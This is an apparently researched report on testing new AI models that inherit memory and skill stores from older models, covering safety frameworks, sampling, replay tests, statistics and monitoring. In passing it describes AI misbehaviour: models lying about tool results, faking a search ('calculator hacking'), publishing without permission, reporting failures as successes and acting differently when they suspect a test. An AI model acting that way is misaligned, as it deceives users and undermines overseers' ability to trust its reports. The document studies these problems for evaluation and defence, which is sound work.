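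Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a set of protocols for severe risks from highly capable models. On its frontier safety page, the company commits to detecting when models reach dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle". A store of memories and skills that fills up after release could change what a model can do during that lifecycle, so testing only on launch day would be a poor way to meet the commitment.

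The April 2026 version of the framework also added a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. A model that reaches one of these gets a proportionate assessment before it reaches a Critical Capability Level. The lower thresholds could help with inherited state even if nobody designed them for it, because a model that crosses the lower level with an empty store will be examined more closely while it is still below the critical one. This protection fails if a store can add more capability than the gap between the two levels, or if the model is below both levels when its store is empty.

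### What the law adds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It is the document that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires on how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and it is also OpenAI's public summary for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It therefore shows how one large developer interprets both sets of rules, though others could interpret them differently.

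OpenAI defines the risks here more broadly than in its *Preparedness Framework*. They include a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the framework concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A capability too limited to cause harm on the framework's scale could be enough for the smaller incident, so an inherited store might matter even if it added less to the model's capability.

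Two of OpenAI's commitments could apply to inherited state. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that reasoning might fail. When a product is designed to carry memories from one model to the next, a new model running with a filled memory store is clearly foreseeable. If OpenAI's reasoning depends on a test with an empty store, that record is the natural place to mention it. However, the framework's account of how OpenAI analyses risk does not mention memory.

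The European rules also create reasons to test again after release. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a news summary, not a legal text, reports that OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. Connecting a model to a large skill library could count as a new integration. Slow growth in a library the model can already read probably wouldn't, but the six-month review could still catch it if the reviewers looked for it.

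### What readers can learn from a published test report

Developers publish the results of capability tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For major releases, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its testing, the evaluations for each capability it tracks, its reasons for deploying the model, and any other context that was decisive. It may remove details to protect security or intellectual property.

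A system card could meet that description without stating whether the model had memory switched on during the capability tests, which model had written the notes, or whether each run began with a clean copy. If a card doesn't mention memory, a reader can't tell whether the store was empty. Testers commonly use a fresh environment to keep runs independent, but they may instead have given the model a notebook and regarded it as part of the agent software.

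"Memory on" would also be ambiguous, because a model that starts a test with an empty notebook and fills it along the way has memory but inherits nothing. To support a claim about the product that existing customers will use, the card would have to list the memory stores the model started with and report its scores with those stores in place. If the model was tested only with an empty store, the card could state that limit in one sentence.

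## What a test before release would need

No developer seems to have published a protocol for testing a new model on inherited state, but researchers have worked out most of the parts. A developer could combine them into six steps:

1. Choose a random sample of stores, and search separately for the stores most likely to help with a dangerous task.
2. Freeze a snapshot of each store, a copy from a known date that every tested model receives unchanged.
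3. Remove any answers to the test tasks from the snapshots.
4. Run the old and new models on the same tasks in isolated environments.
5. Compare the results store by store.
6. Decide what to do, using rules written down before the results came in.

Choosing the stores is probably the hardest step, because the most realistic ones belong to other people.

### Where to get the stores

| Source | Realism | Privacy | Cost | Large or specialised libraries |
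|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real stores, with consent | Highest | Notes may mention people who didn't agree | Low, but slow to collect | Few, if specialised firms refuse |
| De-identified real stores | High, unless cleaning damages the notes | Some risk that readers recognise the owner | Moderate | Only from products whose data the developer may use |
| Stores grown by running the old model | Medium | No customer data | High | Any field, but weeks of growth and not years |
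| Synthetic stores | Lowest | No customer data | Low | Any size or field |

A developer can ask customers for copies of their memory and skill stores. One person's consent isn't enough, because user memories often contain facts about colleagues or relatives, and a team's skill library has several authors. Asking for consent also biases the sample, because a bank or drug company whose agents have built up an unusual library has the most reason to refuse, and its library may matter most.

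The developer could instead take stores it already has permission to use and remove any information that identifies their owners. OpenAI does this with conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to predict how new models would behave. Software first removed account-linked identifiers and other identifying information, and the researchers published only aggregate results.

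Stores are harder to anonymize than conversations because the names in a store are often the useful part. If software deletes the server's name from the online shop's deployment skill, the skill stops working. Giving each name its own invented replacement, and using it throughout the store and the test environment, would keep the skill working, though a detailed description of a firm's systems might still identify the firm.

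Williams and colleagues used only data that people had let OpenAI use to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. A sample of memory and skill stores with the same gaps would miss most business customers and nearly all coding agents, which probably have the largest skill libraries.

Testers can also build stores by giving the old model weeks of work. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can turn experience into skills, did this in six environments, such as code modification and data processing. In each one, the agent worked through 15 learning tasks. In a separate call, a model read a summary of the agent's attempts and the feedback on them, then added a skill to the library, revised one or made no change. The researchers then froze the library,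 tested the agent on 15 harder tasks, and started the next environment with a fresh library.

A longer run doesn't always produce a better store of memory and skills. Lei and colleagues found that larger libraries and more frequent updates helped in some cases but also added clutter and details that applied to only one task. Agents often did better with the raw records of past attempts than with skills distilled from them. Testers who build these stores should therefore save snapshots at several points and keep the raw records.

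Synthetic stores are the easiest to make, since a person or a model can write them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had models generate about 4,000 interactions for each of their two simulated workplaces, which let them control how the history unfolded and label the important facts in advance. But hand-written histories can hide failures, so Xu and colleagues advise testers to use the agent's own past runs, or at least to report which procedures the written histories contain.

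The developer's own staff can also supply stores. For one experiment, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex. Employees' project stores are real, may be years old and raise fewer privacy problems, but an AI company's code is hardly typical.

A sensible mix would use real stores to estimate how often problems occur, and grown or synthetic ones to cover fields where no customer will share theirs.

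### Freezing and cleaning the snapshots

A snapshot has to contain everything the new model could read in the product, including scripts and the search index. Goyal and Ray saved each store with a checksum, a short code computed from the contents that changes if they do. They also recorded the model and software versions, the settings and the random seeds. Before each run, their software checked that the right models were answering, and stopped if they weren't. It also checked that the old and new embedders produced different vectors, because otherwise the experiment might have compared one embedder with itself under two names.

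Both models need to be tested on the same recent snapshot. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. If the old model's test used March's stores and the new model's used June's, a change in what people had stored could look like an effect of the upgrade.

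The store may also contain answers to the test. If the old model worked on a public benchmark, its notes could include the solutions, and the new model could score well by copying them. The best fix is to write the test tasks after the snapshot date. If the tasks are older, testers can search the store for distinctive phrases or code from the solutions.

New tasks are also a better test of whether a store is useful. In one of Lei and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 started with a library that people had written, and the system revised it as the model worked. Sonnet completed 51.1% of the learning tasks with the finished library and 37.8% with no skills. On the harder tasks it had not seen, it completed 38.9% with or without the library.

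When testers clean the notes, they should delete the solution to a particular test item but leave the general method in place. For example, a test for dangerous cyber capability should include a note that explains how to get past a common type of defence, because the test is meant to measure that kind of help. If testers delete everything relevant to the test, they are again testing the model from a cold start.

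### Replaying past conversations

A developer can get realistic tasks from its own records. Williams and colleagues sampled users' conversations with a current model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit looked for new kinds of misbehaviour. Other models, with fixed instructions, then counted how often each known kind occurred. After the release, the researchers repeated the count on real conversations to see how accurate their predictions were.

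The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. They finalised their predictions for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at its actual rates of misbehaviour.

In 12 of 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. A standard OpenAI test, built from conversations that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. Replay's predictions of the rate itself were off by a factor of 1.75 on average.

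For GPT-5.4, however, replay predicted rates no better overall than assuming they would all stay the same as the previous model's. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own time in service as well as from GPT-5.2's. Differences between the test set-up and the real product caused most of the largest errors. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That roughly indicates how much an older model's part in the earlier conversation matters, although users' requests also changed between the two periods.

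Replayed conversations also look real, which matters because a model that suspects a test may behave differently. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. A well-used project store might similarly make a test more convincing, and an empty one might reveal the test, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Replay is harder with agents because they take actions. The shop's agent can't publish to the live site during a test, since that could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, giving it the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge then had to pick the real session from a pair in which the other was simulated. It chose the simulated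 session 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when the model had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Williams and colleagues describe restoring the conversation but not the user's saved memories. A replay test for inherited state would also have to restore those memories as they were when the user sent the message, because the current version might include notes about how the conversation ended.

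Replay tests how a model behaves under ordinary requests. It can't establish what a determined attacker could get out of the model, because most users don't attempt an attack and the testers don't try to elicit anything themselves. It is also mostly a tool for developers because, as OpenAI acknowledges, AI companies usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers. When Williams and colleagues instead replayed WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose to a factor of 2.44. Outside testers could collect instruction files and skills from public code repositories, but they have no similar source of user memories.

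### Why the store is the unit that counts

If testers ask 50 questions about each of 20 stores, the 1,000 answers are not all independent evidence. If the old model left a project's server settings out of its notes, the new model will probably get every question that depends on them wrong. Goyal and Ray therefore averaged the results for each history and treated each average as a single data point.

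A standard formula estimates how many independent runs a test is worth:

equivalent runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of tasks per store, and ρ measures how similar the results from one store are, from 0 (no more similar than results from different stores) to 1 (identical). With a ρ of 0.3, which is an assumption, the design makes a large difference:

| Stores | Tasks per store | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
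|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 66 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Running ten times as many tasks on the same 20 stores barely reduces the margin of error. For a success rate near 50%, a tester who treats the first row as 1,000 independent runs will report a margin of about 3 points, when the true margin is about 12.

To calculate the margin of error for an upgrade, testers can take the difference between the old and new models' scores on each store, then repeatedly draw whole stores at random from the sample, with replacement, and recompute the average difference. The spread of those averages gives the margin. If several projects share one company's skill library, their stores aren't independent, so testers would draw whole companies instead.

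An average can hide the stores that matter most. If 990 of 1,000 stores have no effect on a model's score and the other ten each raise it by 40 points, the average gain is 0.4 points. A report should therefore give the highest scores and the number of stores above the threshold as well as the average.

### What a clean random sample can rule out

Suppose the testers draw 300 stores at random and find no failures. If a share p of all stores would produce a failure, the chance of drawing none of them is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. By the rule of three, after n clean results the failure rate is probably no higher than 3/n, with 95% confidence.

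In a product with a million stores, a rate of 1% is still 10,000 stores. To bring the limit down to ten stores in a million, the testers would need 300,000 clean results.

The rule also assumes that the test always detects a bad store. If a bad store leads the agent to publish without permission in one session out of ten, ten test sessions will reveal the problem about 65% of the time. If 300 stores all pass that test, the upper limit on the rate of bad stores is about 1.5%. This limit applies only to the population the testers sampled, so if the sample leaves out Enterprise customers, a clean result is no evidence about them.

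Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out any new kind that occurred in more than 0.00286% of conversations. The rule of three would have given a limit nearly seven times lower. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would still probably not appear in a sample of one million.

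### Searching for the strongest stores

A random sample of memory and skill stores can be enough to estimate how often an upgrade causes ordinary problems. But to support a claim that the new model can't do something, testers have to look for exceptional stores, because even one in a million can make the claim false.

Testers can start with stores that might supply a step the new model fails in component tests. Otherwise, they can rank stores by subject, by how well the old model performed with them, and by how many tested procedures they contain. A store's size is a poor guide, given what Lei and colleagues found about large libraries. The old model's score is also an imperfect guide, because that model might have been unable to carry out the most useful procedure.

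Besides searching stores as they are, a red team should try combining skills from several libraries and having the new model improve them, since attackers can do both.

Some stores will score well by luck. Suppose testers screen 200 stores with ten runs each, and the model's true success rate is 20% with every one of them. The top scorer will probably still reach about 60%. Testers need to retest the leading stores on new tasks before they believe the scores.

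Results from the search don't measure how common such stores are, and neither do results from Al-Tawaha and colleagues' deliberately difficult test messages. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for it. Suppose 10,000 of a million stores concern security work. If the testers draw 300 of those and find no failures, at most about 100 security stores are likely to be bad. If they instead draw 300 from the whole million and find no failures, the limit is about 10,000 bad stores.

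### The protocol for a coding agent

In this example, the developer of the coding agent that the online shop uses is about to release a new model. A million projects have stores of memory and skills that the old model helped to write. The numbers below are invented, but a real test could use a similar design.

To test ordinary work, the testers draw 300 project stores at random from customers who have agreed to take part, each with a copy of the project's code. They write ten tasks per project, such as fixing a discount calculation. Each task gives the agent a chance to publish its work, and it is supposed to ask first, so the same runs measure both success and conduct. Both models do every task once with an empty store and once with the old model's store. In 60 of the projects, the new model also writes its own store from the project's history and does the tasks with that, which completes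 the five-run comparison.

To test for dangerous capability, the testers screen 200 stores of memory and skills on simulated cyberattacks. They find 180 by searching for security work and create the other 20 by running the old model on 400 security tasks per store. They then retest the ten strongest stores, along with an empty one, on 20 new attack tasks, running each task ten times per store. They use a version of the new model that rarely refuses, with the same full elicitation for every store.

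**Isolation.** Each run takes place in a fresh container (a sealed-off copy of a computer) that holds the frozen store and has no connection to live systems. A simulated server receives anything the agent publishes. The testers record the result and then delete the container.

The cost depends mainly on the price of a run. In the earlier tests of instruction files, coding agents cost up to $1.30 per task. This estimate assumes $2 for an ordinary task, $10 for a simulated attack, $20 to write a new store and $100 for an hour of staff time:

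| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 300 stores × 10 tasks × 4 conditions × $2 | $24,000 |
| New model's own stores | 60 stores × ($20 + 10 tasks × $2) | $2,400 |
| Growing security stores | 20 stores × 400 tasks × $2 | $16,000 |
| Screening | 200 stores × 5 tasks × 2 runs × $10 | $20,000 |
| Retesting | 11 stores × 20 tasks × 10 runs × $10 | $22,000 |
| Staff | 300 hours × $100 | $30,000 |
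| Total | | $114,400 |

The total would be $452,000 if every run and every new store cost five times as much. Writing ten good tasks for each of 300 projects could also take much longer than 300 hours, unless the testers can adapt tasks from work the customers did after the snapshot date. By contrast, Goyal and Ray's 1,440 repair evaluations with small models cost about $221.

A smaller firm could skip the search for dangerous capability, which is the developer's job, and test its own few stores on ordinary tasks.

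### From results to a decision

The developer should write its decision rules before it sees any results, as Goyal and Ray did with their predictions. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions publicly, and later found that a copying error in one of the comparison figures had made their method look better than it was. They corrected the error and published both versions of the result.

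| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The new model does at least as well with inherited stores as with empty ones, conduct is acceptable, and capability is below the threshold even at the top of the margin of error | Release with the stores in place |
| Scores with inherited stores are at least 10 points lower than with the new model's own, and the original history still exists | Rebuild the store from the history and retest |
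| The failures come from a few identifiable skills | Withhold those skills until someone has corrected and retested them |
| The tests find no serious failure, but important groups of customers are missing from the sample | Release in stages |
| Any realistic store, including an empty one, takes capability to the threshold, or the margin of error reaches it | Delay until further tests rule this out or the developer has safeguards for that level |

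More than one row can apply. Suppose the new model completes 78% of ordinary tasks with inherited stores and 74% with its own. It publishes without asking in four of the 300 projects, and all four have the same shared deployment skill. The strongest security store raises the model's success rate at simulated attacks from 12% to 21%, below the 50% threshold.

The old stores are worth keeping rather than rebuilding, but the developer has to withhold the deployment skill for now, because four projects in 300 would mean about 13,000 in a million. Since the test used only 20 attack tasks, the true attack success rate could be as high as 39%, which is still below the threshold. Once the skill is withheld, the developer can retest the four projects and begin a staged release, starting with the kinds of customer in the sample.

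If the strongest store had produced a score of 44%, the margin of error would have extended well past 50%, and the developer would have had to delay the release. Repeating the same 20 tasks would barely narrow that margin. The testers would need more tasks, because the claim is now about one particular store and the uncertainty comes mainly from which tasks are chosen.

Withholding a skill can prevent an accident, but it doesn't lower a dangerous capability. An attacker may have saved a copy.

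### Stores the developer can't see

Many memory stores never reach the model's developer. Coding agents keep files on users' machines, and companies that build on a model through an API can keep memories in their own databases or with a third-party memory service. The developer may not know that these stores exist, let alone which model wrote them.

It would help if products labeled each note with its date, the model that wrote it, and the versions of the prompt and search index. Goyal and Ray recommend this because it makes failures easier to trace. After an upgrade, software could then list the skills that older models wrote and ask the customer to check them. But the labels are mainly useful to people and software, and less so to the agent reading the notes. When Xu and colleagues recorded the tool's version in an agent's memory file, out-of-date notes still lowered success by 20 points,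 compared with 27 without the record.

Customers can also run tests themselves. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a method for agents that investigate technical faults. The software replays a past investigation with a new model, giving the model the recorded results of each tool call so that nothing touches a live system. It then compares the old and new models' observations, inferences and final verdicts. In the paper's example, a team replays 50 saved cases and measures how often the new model reaches the same verdict and how often it changes its plan.

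A developer could send out a similar kit and ask customers to return only the scores, which would keep their notes private. But the new model could agree with the old one and still be wrong, and the recordings are of little use once the new model makes a tool call that the old one never made. All 50 cases would also come from one customer's store, so they would reveal little about anyone else's. Short checks are better at catching an obviously bad upgrade than at approving a good one, as Goyal and Ray found with their 20-question version. The kit should also leave out dangerous-capability tasks, since attackers could get hold of them and future models might train on them.

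After releasing a model, the developer can monitor how it behaves. OpenAI has models scan past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for points where the user's mood worsens, and then assess whether ChatGPT's behaviour was the cause. This would miss cases where an agent reports a failed software release as a success, because the user has no reason to be annoyed yet.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that reads the request and the retrieved memories before the model replies, and predicts whether the reply will be unsafe. It caught 97.0% of the memory-induced violations in the simulated medical practice and 98.4% in the registrar's office, but it also raised many false alarms. When it raises an alarm, the product can drop the suspect memories, answer without memory or ask for a check. Such a monitor could run on a customer's own machine, so no notes would have to leave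 it.

A product could also report whether each session started with inherited notes, and which model wrote them, without sending the notes themselves. During a staged release, the developer could compare incidents in sessions with and without inherited notes. The comparison would be imperfect because customers with inherited notes probably use the product more and give their agents harder work. Still, a sharp rise in incidents among those customers would be a reason to pause the rollout.

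Monitoring comes too late for a capability that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone uses it. It also doesn't cover customers who share no data and keep their notes elsewhere. The developer can tell those customers which kinds of store it tested and leave a wider safety margin for the kinds it couldn't test.
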